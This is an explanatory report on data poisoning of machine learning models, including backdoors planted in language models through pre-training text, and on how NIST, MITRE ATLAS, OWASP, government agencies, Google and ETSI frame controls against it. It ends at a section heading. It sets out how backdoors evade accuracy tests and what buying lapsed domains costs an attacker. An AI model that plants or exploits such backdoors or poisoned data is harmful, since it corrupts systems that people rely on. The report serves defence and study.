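# Security frameworks for machine learning systems and their guidance on data poisoning

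## What data poisoning is and where it enters a machine learning pipeline

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds examples to a machine learning model's training data, or alters existing ones, so that the resulting model misbehaves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which traces the first known case of poisoning to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated detection signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models. Government agencies, standards bodies and companies now publish security frameworks for AI systems, which recommend specific safeguards, called controls, against poisoning. Judging those controls requires a rough understanding of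 how a model learns and who can contribute to its training data.

### How examples become behaviour

A model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training sets those values. In classification, the simplest case, each training example pairs an input (a photograph, say) with a label for what it shows. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write training as a search for the parameters Θ* that give the smallest total error over all S examples:

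$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} L\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

Here F_Θ(x_i) is the model's output for the i-th input, z_i is that input's label, and the loss L measures how far the output is from the label. Language models are trained the same way, except that they learn to predict the next fragment of a text, so the labels come from the text itself.

Poisoning exploits that sum. Each example adds one term to it, and an attacker's term counts as much as anyone else's. Suppose a few hundred pictures of stop signs carry a yellow sticker and the label "speed limit". The parameters with the lowest total loss will then be ones that classify a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. The algorithm works as designed, and the attacker doesn't have to break into the computer it runs on. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the information sheet *AI Data Security*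 (2025) with CISA, the FBI and the Australian, New Zealand and UK cyber agencies. This joint data security guidance, as we call it below, starts from the same premise that a model learns its decision logic from data, so control over the data gives control over the logic.

### The training pipeline and who can add to it

The training pipeline runs from data collection to model deployment, and the people who can tamper with it differ from stage to stage.

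Collection is the stage most open to outsiders. Developers of large models scrape text and images from many public websites, so anyone who can publish a page, edit a public encyclopedia or buy a lapsed web domain can put material where it may be scraped. Smaller datasets can be exposed too. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that an outsider could contribute to a company's spam-filter data by emailing its staff.

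The next stage is labelling. If human annotators do it, a dishonest one can assign any label he chooses. In malware detection, outsiders submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, and anti-virus signatures or some other external method determine the labels. An attacker who submits files therefore controls the examples but not their labels.

In pre-training, a large model learns general patterns from an enormous body of mostly unlabelled data. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than any team could read. Strangers who can get material into the scraped data could poison it. They may not need to contribute much, since *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) cites experiments in which a near-constant number of poisoned documents sufficed, whatever the size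 of the model. Many organisations download a model that somebody else has pre-trained, and so inherit the effects of whatever was in that developer's data.

Fine-tuning adapts the pre-trained model to a task with a much smaller, curated dataset. Sources disagree about how exposed this stage is. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, treat fine-tuning data as usually private and safe, so they study an attacker who can reach only the public pre-training text. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* describes fine-tuning as arguably the more accessible target. Both can be right, because the risk depends on who supplies the data. A bank that writes its own few thousand examples mainly has to worry about its staff and suppliers, whereas a developer that gathers example instructions from many participants may receive poisoned ones from strangers.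 Each poisoned example also makes up a larger share of a small dataset.

Developers often train chatbots further using human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that this model scores highly. The raters therefore supply training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite evidence that a malicious rater could use this to make the chatbot give forbidden answers whenever a user types a particular word.

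Models often keep learning after deployment. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, depicts the pipeline as a loop in which data from daily operation flows back into continuous or periodic fine-tuning. Every user then contributes to the training data, and the best-known real poisoning incidents happened this way. For this reason, the NSA and its partner agencies want user feedback handled to the same security standard as the original training data.

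### Availability, targeted, backdoor and clean-label poisoning

Availability poisoning degrades a model's performance on most inputs. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers wrote spam training examples containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate messages. In the sample runs of *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), adding a single example raised the error of a handwritten-digit classifier from 2–5% to 15–20%. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports the same result but explains that it was the best of five attempts from different starting points, and that without the retries the attacker needed at least 4–6% of the training data to do the same damage.

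Targeted poisoning changes a model's output on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. Shafahi and colleagues took a trained image network, retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish, and added one poisoned image to the 1,800 training images. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different test photograph as the target, and the network misclassified the target every time. The set-up helped, as they acknowledge, because the retrained layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images and so was bound to fit every image, including the poisoned one. When they retrained all the layers of a different network, the attack needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

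Their extra picture also carried the correct label, which makes this clean-label poisoning, because the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. The picture looked like a dog to a person, but changes too faint to see had moved it next to the chosen fish in the network's internal representation. Retraining shifted the boundary between the two classes to keep the altered picture on the dog side, which put the fish there too. An annotator who checks every label in such a dataset will find nothing to correct. Clean-label describes what the attacker controls, so it can overlap with the other categories. Availability poisoning and backdoors can also be clean-label, though according to Vassilev and colleagues a clean-label backdoor typically takes more poisoned examples.

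A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Gu and colleagues built one by adding copies of traffic-sign photographs to a training set, with a small yellow square pasted onto each stop sign and the label changed to "speed limit". The resulting model read 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. It also misread, with 95% confidence, a real stop sign near their office that had a yellow Post-it note on it.

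A targeted attack works on inputs the attacker picked in advance. A backdoor trigger such as a sticker works on almost any stop sign, including signs the attacker has never seen, but someone has to put the sticker on the sign. Vassilev and colleagues therefore describe backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the data the model later receives. That now looks too strict, because one of the triggers that Hu and colleagues tested was an ordinary-looking kind of file path that the victim's own requests can contain. The attacker doesn't have to do anything after the model is deployed.

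### Model poisoning and malicious input at run time

Model poisoning, which is often confused with data poisoning, tampers with a model's parameters or the updates sent to it, not with its training data. It is most common in federated learning, where many participants train local copies of a model and send their updates to a central server. A hostile participant can send a harmful update without revealing any training examples. A supplier can also deliver a model it has tampered with.

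The distinction between poisoned data and a compromised model is not always clear. In the scenario Gu and colleagues considered, a contractor poisons the dataset while training the model, and the customer receives only the finished parameters. The customer cannot detect the attack by inspecting its own data, however carefully it does so.

Attacks that use malicious input at run time are less closely related to data poisoning. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Neither changes the model, and the next clean input gets a normal answer. Poisoning changes the model's parameters, and the effect lasts until someone removes it. Poisoning can also work when the attacker can't alter the input. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants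 a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit the competitor's messages but may well be able to add to the filter's training data.

Sources disagree about what counts as poisoning. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques, uses the term "RAG poisoning" for corrupting the documents that a language model looks up while it answers. Kiribuchi and colleagues classify this technique as prompt injection, which seems right because the documents don't change the model itself.

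### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

The standard check on a new model is to measure its accuracy on examples held back from training. Availability poisoning damages performance on most inputs, so this check usually detects it, unless the attacker has also corrupted the held-back examples. However, by then the developer has already paid for the training run.

A backdoor escapes for a reason that simple arithmetic makes plain. If a fraction q of the test examples contains the trigger, then

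measured accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on clean inputs + q × accuracy on triggered inputs.

The tester does not know the trigger, so q is zero or close to it, and the last term is negligible however badly the model behaves on triggered inputs. On clean images, the sign classifier scored 90.0% without a backdoor, 89.3% with the yellow-square backdoor, and 90.2% with a backdoor triggered by a flower.

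The test might still reveal some attacks. When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a tester who checked each type of sign separately might have noticed. But this helps only against a careless attacker, since a careful one could have used the flower trigger instead.

Language models show the same pattern. Hu and colleagues trained models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then fine-tuned them on clean data. Before fine-tuning, their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. After fine-tuning, the poisoned models produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts containing the more effective of the two triggers. These models had 4 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, but the attack grew more reliable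 with each increase in size the researchers tried.

Targeted poisoning is similarly hard to detect from test accuracy. In the dog-and-fish experiment, one wrong answer among the 1,099 test images changes accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance

If testing the finished model can miss poisoned data, it makes sense to protect the data earlier. The frameworks do this with three tools from ordinary computer security.

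A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if the file changes. A dataset's publisher lists the hash of each file, the user recomputes it after downloading, and a mismatch means the file is not the one the publisher listed. The NSA and its partners tell users to discard any data that fails the check.

A digital signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key approved a particular file. A hash alone doesn't help if an attacker can replace both the file and its published hash, but to forge a signature the attacker would need the signer's secret key. The joint data security guidance recommends that organisations sign the original version of a dataset and that whoever revises it later sign the revision.

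Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and what was done to it. It lets an investigator trace a bad example back to its source and find what else arrived by the same route. The agencies recommend keeping this record in a signed, append-only log so that no single person can alter past entries unnoticed.

None of these tools checks the content of the data. The doctored dog picture would have a valid hash, and a valid signature if it was in the dataset when the publisher signed it.

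### Six kinds of control

Other safeguards therefore have to deal with poison that arrives through legitimate channels. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the research on defences by whether they act before, during or after training. The frameworks cover more ground than that research does, and their controls fall into six kinds, which later sections take in turn:

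- vetting the sources of data and checking what arrives from them
- recording provenance and signing datasets and models
- screening training data for suspect examples
- limiting, during training, the effect that any poisoned example can have
- testing the trained model for planted behaviour
- monitoring the deployed model and the data that flows back from it, and responding when something looks wrong

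## The main security frameworks and what kind of guidance each gives

The frameworks that recommend these kinds of controls differ in purpose as well as content. NIST AI 100-2 and MITRE ATLAS classify attacks. OWASP, a software security foundation, lists risks and suggests remedies for each. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its Cyber AI Profile help an organisation decide which risks to deal with and who is responsible for them. The joint data security guidance, Google's SAIF and the ETSI baseline set out practices to adopt.

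This grouping is rough, since NIST AI 100-2 also discusses mitigations and Google also publishes a list of risks. But a document's purpose explains much of what it leaves out. For example, a taxonomy of attacks is unlikely to include instructions for managing signing keys.

### NIST AI 100-2 and MITRE ATLAS

NIST AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, is for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. The current edition dates from March 2025, and its six authors come from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the US and UK governments' AI institutes. It classifies attacks by the type of system (predictive or generative), the stage of the model's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

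An index then gives each type of attack a code, grouped by the harm it does. NISTAML.01 covers attacks on availability, NISTAML.02 attacks on integrity (the model works but gives wrong outputs that suit the attacker), NISTAML.03 privacy, NISTAML.04 misuse and NISTAML.05 the supply chain. The codes are useful for tagging incidents and test results. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index begins, so anyone who builds software around the codes should check for corrections.

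The NIST document also describes mitigations for each attack and their known limits. It does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends heavily on the application. NIST states that the document creates neither a legal requirement nor a legal defence, so following it would not automatically protect a company that shipped a poisoned model.

MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATLAS. It grew out of a threat matrix that MITRE, Microsoft and other organisations released in 2020, and its layout comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A tactic in ATLAS is an attacker's goal at one stage of an operation, such as gaining access to the victim's system. A technique is a way of achieving that goal and has its own code, such as AML.T0020 for Poison Training Data. ATLAS also contains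 a list of mitigations and case studies that describe real attacks and research demonstrations as sequences of techniques.

ATLAS is best suited to security staff, including red teams, who simulate attacks to test their own organisation's defences. Unlike the NIST taxonomy, it has no fixed editions, because MITRE keeps revising it. Its use is voluntary.

NIST's index is organized by the harm to the model, whereas ATLAS is organized by the attacker's actions. NIST is more useful to a developer choosing a training method, and ATLAS to an investigator reconstructing a break-in.

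### OWASP's two guides

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is best known for its Top 10 list of security risks in web applications. Its volunteers now publish a similar Top 10 for applications built on large language models. The 2025 edition, released in November 2024, describes each risk, gives examples and attack scenarios, and lists ways to prevent it. It is written for developers and security staff who build products on a language model, many of whom will never train one.

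The first edition, in 2023, ranked Training Data Poisoning third. The 2025 edition ranks it fourth, under the broader heading Data and Model Poisoning (LLM04:2025). The ranking reflects the contributors' judgement rather than a count of incidents, so the lower rank is not evidence that poisoning has become rarer.

OWASP's AI Exchange is much longer than the Top 10 and covers every kind of AI, including the image classifiers and spam filters that the Top 10 leaves out. Its contributors keep the website updated. They group threats by whether they arise through use of a model, during development or against the running system, and link each threat to named controls. This makes the Exchange the better place to look up a specific defence against poisoning, while the Top 10 is easier to hand to a product team. Both are voluntary, although contributors to the Exchange have also supplied its material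 for formal standards work.

### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Cyber AI Profile

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (the AI RMF), first released on 26 January 2023, is the least technical of the documents compared here. It is meant for any organisation that designs, develops, uses or evaluates AI, and it groups the work of managing AI risk under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It lists security among the properties of a trustworthy system, along with fairness, privacy and others. It mentions data poisoning as a common security concern but leaves the methods for preventing it to other documents.

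NIST is revising the AI RMF, and the published instructions for the revision have little to do with security. According to the web edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

The Cyber AI Profile is more directly relevant to machine learning. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve. The framework groups these outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each function divides into categories and subcategories, and a profile explains what the subcategories mean for a particular sector or technology.

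*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Poisoning falls mainly under the first, though a security tool trained on poisoned data would also weaken an organisation's defences. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the draft advises organisations to include data poisoning in their risk assessments and to check the provenance and integrity of training data as rigorously as they check software and hardware.

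The Profile remains a preliminary draft. NIST issued it on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and received more than 1,400. NIST had planned to release the next stage, an initial public draft, during 2026, but in late 2026 its web page for the document, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

The next version may look quite different. The December draft gives each subcategory a priority from 1 (high) to 3 ("foundational"), so that an organisation with limited money knows where to begin. Commenters found the scheme unclear. In NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, the agency set out four options:

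- keep three levels and define them better
- add a fourth level for work that has to come first
- replace priorities with a scale showing how far AI changes ordinary security practice
- have no priorities at all

NIST prefers the last option, mainly because hospitals, shops and power companies face different risks, so a single ranking won't suit them all. An organisation that also uses another profile might find the two rankings conflict. Priorities also go out of date quickly because the field changes so fast, and a manager whose most urgent need is in the lowest tier could have trouble getting a budget for it.

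These are reasonable points, but without the numbers a small team would have to work out for itself whether to prioritize checking its training data over, say, tightening access to its servers. The scale showing how far AI changes ordinary practice would have helped most with poisoning, where the difficulty is knowing when ordinary security is no longer enough.

A second dispute concerns that boundary. Where the draft identifies nothing specific to AI, it says that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". NIST gives the example of encryption, which works the same way on a model's parameters as on any stored file. Some commenters objected that the phrase hides what is new about AI, and named training data among the risks that go beyond standard controls. Both sides are partly right about poisoning, because checking the hash of a dataset is no different from checking the hash of a program,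 but ordinary security practice has no real equivalent of deciding whether a correctly labelled photograph will corrupt a classifier. NIST now proposes to write "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified" instead, which doesn't imply that existing practice is sufficient everywhere. However, the proposed definition of the phrase still says that the existing security programme is sufficient, so the change only partly answers the objection.

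### The unfinished control overlays

The Profile describes outcomes. NIST lists specific safeguards in a separate catalogue of security and privacy controls, Special Publication 800-53. Two of these controls, SR-4 on provenance and SI-7 on the integrity of software and information, are relevant to poisoning, though NIST wrote them for information systems in general.

An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that this involves selecting controls, modifying them where the technology brings unusual risks, adding guidance, and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open. As a hypothetical example, a general control might require an organisation to check the integrity of important files at an interval it chooses. An overlay could name the training set as one of those files and require a check before every training run.

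An overlay could matter more than another voluntary framework. US federal agencies already choose controls from SP 800-53 to secure their systems, so they could add the overlay to their security plans as part of that process.

NIST plans overlays for five uses:

- generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- predictive AI, including fine-tuning it
- single AI agents
- systems of several agents
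- AI developers

NIST has not finished any of its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. The outline was still the newest overlay text on the project's NIST page in late 2026.

NIST's decision to start with predictive AI helps anyone worried about a poisoned fine-tuning set. But the overlay for developers would probably matter most for poisoning in pre-training, because developers choose and process that data. NIST describes the developer overlay as a mapping between SP 800-53 and its existing advice to AI developers, and says even that depends on resources. Until NIST finishes the overlays, an agency can use the general controls but has to work out for itself how they apply to a training set.

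### "Super intelligence" in US government documents

Anyone searching for these documents now needs both old and new names. The White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". NIST renamed the overlay project on 20 October, changing its abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS. The Cyber AI Profile is now called the Cyber SI Profile on its project page, but the draft itself keeps the old title. ExecutiveGov now refers to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, while the 2025 joint data security guidance lists an Artificial Intelligence Security Center as an author.

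The new term covers the same technology as "AI". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order adopts the existing statutory definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. A spam filter therefore counts as super intelligence in federal usage. The order does not change earlier publications or bind foreign governments and standards bodies, so the ETSI baseline still refers to AI. The order also starts work on a new statutory definition, which could eventually change what the term covers.

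### Practices from governments, Google and ETSI

The joint data security guidance from the NSA and its partners has been at version 1.0 since May 2025. It is for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, particularly defence contractors, owners of national security systems, US federal civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It gives ten general practices and covers three risks in more depth: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift (a gradual change in the data a system receives).

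Only some of the ten practices address poisoning. Reliable sourcing, hashes and signatures address it directly, and access controls and trusted computing infrastructure make it harder for an intruder to alter a dataset. Encryption, privacy techniques and secure deletion mainly protect the secrecy of data. The agencies use the AI RMF's six stages of an AI system's life to show when each of the three risks applies. Supply chain risk applies at every stage, and the risk of maliciously modified data applies from collection onwards, including after deployment.

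The guidance does not fully suit its readers, because an organisation that buys a finished language model cannot sign or inspect the data that its supplier trained it on. The agencies advise such buyers to seek assurances from the supplier, which leaves the problem to whoever can check those assurances. Although senior agencies wrote the information sheet, it only recommends steps and imposes no penalty for ignoring them.

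Google introduced its Secure AI Framework, SAIF, in June 2023. The original version consists of six broad elements, such as extending an organisation's existing security foundations to AI and bringing AI into its threat detection and response. These are too general to help an engineer decide what to do about a suspect dataset. Google later added a more practical risk map, which covers an AI system from data through infrastructure and model to application. It shows where risks, including data poisoning, fall in that sequence and lists controls for them.

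The map also distinguishes organisations that create models from those that only use them, and makes the creators responsible for preventing poisoning. This division helps a small company decide what it can do itself. SAIF 2.0, from October 2025, concentrates on AI agents. SAIF is one company's advice, and adopting it is voluntary.

The last of the seven frameworks began as the voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification that spring and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223, dated December 2025. National standards bodies vote on European Standards, so it was reviewed more widely than the specification.

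Its provisions apply to named roles: developers, system operators and data custodians, who control access to the data and how others may use it. It also separates what an organisation "shall" do from what it "should" do. An assessor can ask for evidence on each "shall" provision, which would be much harder with SAIF's broad elements. ETSI standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

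The seven frameworks compare as follows:

| Framework | Author | Type | Version | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | NIST and outside researchers | Classifies attacks and discusses mitigations | March 2025 | Voluntary |
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE | Classifies attacker techniques and lists mitigations | Updated continually | Voluntary |
| OWASP's AI guidance | OWASP volunteers | Lists risks with remedies | Top 10 for LLM applications: 2025 edition; AI Exchange: updated continually | Voluntary |
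| NIST's risk frameworks | NIST | Organise risk management | AI RMF 1.0 (January 2023), under revision; Cyber AI Profile, preliminary draft (December 2025) | Voluntary |
| Joint data security guidance | Six agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK | Sets out practices | 1.0 (May 2025) | Government advice |
| SAIF | Google | Sets out practices, with a risk map | 2.0 (October 2025) | Company advice |
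| ETSI baseline | ETSI, from a UK government code | Sets out practices as requirements and recommendations | EN 304 223 (December 2025) | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |

### One hijacked domain under three classifications

The frameworks categorize attacks differently, so the same incident can get several labels. For example, a publisher might distribute a large image dataset as a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, to avoid hosting billions of pictures. Years later, the owner of one website lets its domain lapse, and an attacker buys it and puts new pictures at the old addresses. The list hasn't changed, but everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the attacker's pictures.

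In NIST's index, the code depends on how those pictures affect the model. If they damage it generally, the code is Data Poisoning (NISTAML.013). Otherwise it is Targeted Poisoning (NISTAML.024) or Backdoor Poisoning (NISTAML.023). An investigator who discovers the hijacked domain may not know for weeks which effect the attacker intended, and so may be unable to assign a precise code at first.

The clean-label codes are harder to apply. As in clean-label poisoning, the attacker here cannot change the labels, because the captions are in the publisher's list. But the attacker can choose pictures that do not fit the captions, so the labels may look plainly wrong to anyone who checks. NIST has clean-label codes for predictive AI (NISTAML.012 and NISTAML.021) but none for generative AI. If one laboratory trains a classifier on the dataset and another trains an image generator on it, a clean-label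 code is available only for the classifier, even though the attack is the same.

The taxonomy is also inconsistent about supply chains. Its chapter on generative AI discusses data poisoning under supply chain attacks, but its index lists only Model Poisoning (NISTAML.051) under that heading. A company that used the index to count its supply chain incidents would miss the hijacked domain.

ATLAS describes the same incident as a sequence of steps. Buying the domain is a form of Acquire Infrastructure (AML.T0008.002, Domains). Preparing the pictures is Poison Training Data (AML.T0020), and putting them at the old addresses is Publish Poisoned Datasets (AML.T0019). When a victim downloads them, the attack becomes AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010.002, Data). ATLAS also has a case study of this kind of attack. Unlike NIST, it doesn't divide poisoning by effect, so Poison Training Data covers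 general damage, targeted errors and backdoors.

OWASP's Top 10 classifies the attack as Data and Model Poisoning (LLM04:2025). Supply Chain (LLM03:2025) also fits because it covers third-party datasets. Strictly, neither category applies if the victim is training an ordinary image classifier, because the list concerns applications of language models. The AI Exchange is not limited to language models and classifies the attack as data poisoning during development.

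| Part of the attack | NIST AI 100-2 | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the lapsed domain | No code | AML.T0008.002 | No entry |
| Replacing the pictures | NISTAML.013, .023 or .024, depending on the effect | AML.T0020 and AML.T0019 | LLM04:2025 |
| Delivery through a third-party dataset | No supply chain code for data | AML.T0010.002 | LLM03:2025 |

The frameworks differ most in how they use the term "model poisoning". NIST reserves it for tampering with the model itself and has three codes for it in predictive AI, covering attacks on availability, attacks on integrity and attacks through the supply chain. OWASP's Top 10 combines model and data poisoning in one entry. The AI Exchange uses "model poisoning" as a broad term that includes data poisoning. Statistics on how common model poisoning is therefore mean little without the definition used.

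Practitioners can avoid most of these problems if, before choosing a code, they record what the attacker controlled, where the data entered the pipeline and how the model now behaves. They can then use the same record to support whichever label a customer or regulator asks for.

### From ATLAS threats to SP 800-53 controls

In the MITRE report *SAFE-AI*, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (April 2025) try to show federal agencies which SP 800-53 controls apply to each ATLAS technique, which ATLAS itself doesn't do. They wrote it because agencies were adopting AI before NIST had adapted its control catalogue. NIST's overlays are supposed to fill the same gap officially.

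NIST's lists of AI risks are too coarse for this purpose. Kressel and colleagues reproduce one with twelve entries, ranging from invented facts to environmental damage. They attribute it to the AI RMF, but it comes from NIST's 2024 companion document on generative AI. None of the entries they reproduce names data poisoning, and the closest is the untraceable use of third-party components. ATLAS is much more specific, so Kressel and colleagues start from its techniques and add accidental threats, which can do similar damage.

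They then ask which of four parts of the system a threat affects:

- the environment, meaning infrastructure, networks, computing and storage
- the AI platform, meaning the operating system and software
- the AI model
- the AI data used for training and tuning

A table lists the SP 800-53 controls that address each threat to each part of the system. The split matters because the same control can require different work in different parts. On a storage server, for example, access control means limiting who can log in, but on a training set it should also cover who may add or relabel examples. An agency that checked only the server might approve a system in which any annotator could insert a backdoor.

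The last part of the method covers residual risk, which is the risk the controls cannot remove. Kressel and colleagues expect the organisation to accept it, transfer it (through insurance, for instance) or manage it in some other way. They also supply interview questions and answers for the assessors who check whether the controls work, since an assessor used to ordinary software may not know what to ask about a model.

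SAFE-AI fits into NIST's Risk Management Framework, a seven-step process for securing federal information systems that is separate from the AI RMF. It changes three of the steps: preparing, selecting controls and assessing them. In the preparation step, it alters only four of eighteen tasks. These changes include appointing AI experts and reconsidering how much AI risk the organisation will tolerate. Assessors can therefore keep using a process they know, which is probably SAFE-AI's main advantage over an entirely new framework.

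SAFE-AI helps less when an agency buys its model. Kressel and colleagues expect most organisations to buy because training a large model costs so much, and they concede that a buyer has little or no way to determine the risks of running it. The supplier controls the training data, and the buyer can't apply most of the controls that SAFE-AI would assign to that data, which leaves much of the poisoning risk as residual risk. The report also covers many but not all ATLAS techniques, and it represents MITRE's views, not US government policy.

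### Published criticism, and Cisco's claim about ATLAS

Kressel and colleagues argue that existing risk frameworks don't comprehensively cover the risks of AI. Some commenters on the Cyber AI Profile complained more narrowly that such guidance has no agreed minimum standards. NIST records a suggestion to set minimums for areas including logging, provenance checks and the tests a system must pass before returning to service after an incident. Without them, two organisations can both claim to track provenance when one keeps a signed record of every change and the other has a spreadsheet of supplier names.

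Cisco argues in its *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* (2025) that ATLAS, NIST AI 100-2 and OWASP's lists each cover only part of the problem, and it offers its own framework as a way to bring the parts together. The first claim is largely right. In the hijacked domain example, NIST has no code for buying the domain, and ATLAS doesn't distinguish a backdoor from general damage. But Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers conclude they need something new. It also has ties to one of the documents it criticizes, since two of NIST AI 100-2's six authors work at Cisco.

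ATLAS has a numbered list of mitigations, several of which address poisoning directly, although Cisco also claims that it prescribes no controls. Sanitize Training Data (AML.M0007) advises organisations to find and remove or repair poisoned examples before training, and to repeat the process for models that keep learning. Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (AML.M0025) calls for a detailed history of each dataset, including its source and any changes. Other entries cover verifying datasets and models, testing a model before use and restricting access to stored data. The page for each technique, including Poison Training Data, links to the mitigations that apply to it.

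ATLAS prescribes controls only in a loose sense, because it recommends them without enough detail for anyone to check compliance. Most of its mitigations are a few sentences long. They don't specify how much of a dataset to inspect, how many poisoned examples a filter should catch or what evidence would satisfy an auditor, and no one has to adopt them. MITRE's staff evidently saw a need for more detail, since SAFE-AI takes its threats from ATLAS but its controls from SP 800-53.

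## Choosing data sources and checking downloads

Poisoned data is easiest to deal with before training, by choosing sources carefully and checking that each download matches what its publisher collected. Earlier research on poisoning had mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an outsider could get material into a large public dataset. They described two cheap ways to do it, and much of the frameworks' advice on sources and downloads addresses them.

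### Split-view poisoning

The hijacked domain described earlier is an example of split-view poisoning, in which the publisher and a later user see different content at the same address. Publishers list addresses instead of hosting the pictures because of copyright, privacy and storage. The five billion pictures listed in LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes. The attacker only has to keep the domain and doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset.

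Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten such datasets an attacker could take over. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May and August 2022 and counted it as expired if all four lookups found no record. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and ranked them by the number of images per dollar. About $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is roughly 41,000 or 75,000 images. A budget of $1,000 goes further:

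| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on expired domains | Minimum share $1,000 buys | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
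| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |

These shares come from the paper's table, where the ten datasets range from 0.01% to 0.61%. The paper's text gives a slightly higher range, 0.02% to 0.79%, without explaining the difference.

Older lists tend to contain more lapsed domains, but new ones aren't safe either. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images, because its publishers had spent nearly a year collecting the images and some domains had lapsed in that time.

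An attacker who controls the pictures can't change their captions, but can choose which captions to exploit. To make a model label an unrelated photograph as an apple, Carlini and colleagues found 1,000 images on affordable domains whose captions contained "apple". In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced all 1,000 with that photograph. They did the same for nine other labels, keeping the total price of the domains under $1,000, and trained a model that matches pictures to captions. The attack worked for six of the ten photographs. A similar attack, meant to make an image safety filter flag harmless photographs as obscene, worked for nine of ten. Ten targets and one training run give only a rough success rate, but each target required changing only 0.00025% of the dataset.

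People were still downloading these lists. The researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned the datasets this way. They found one suspicious domain in CC-3M, which belonged to a speculator serving advertisements, and none in LAION-400M.

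### Frontrunning and the 6.5% estimate

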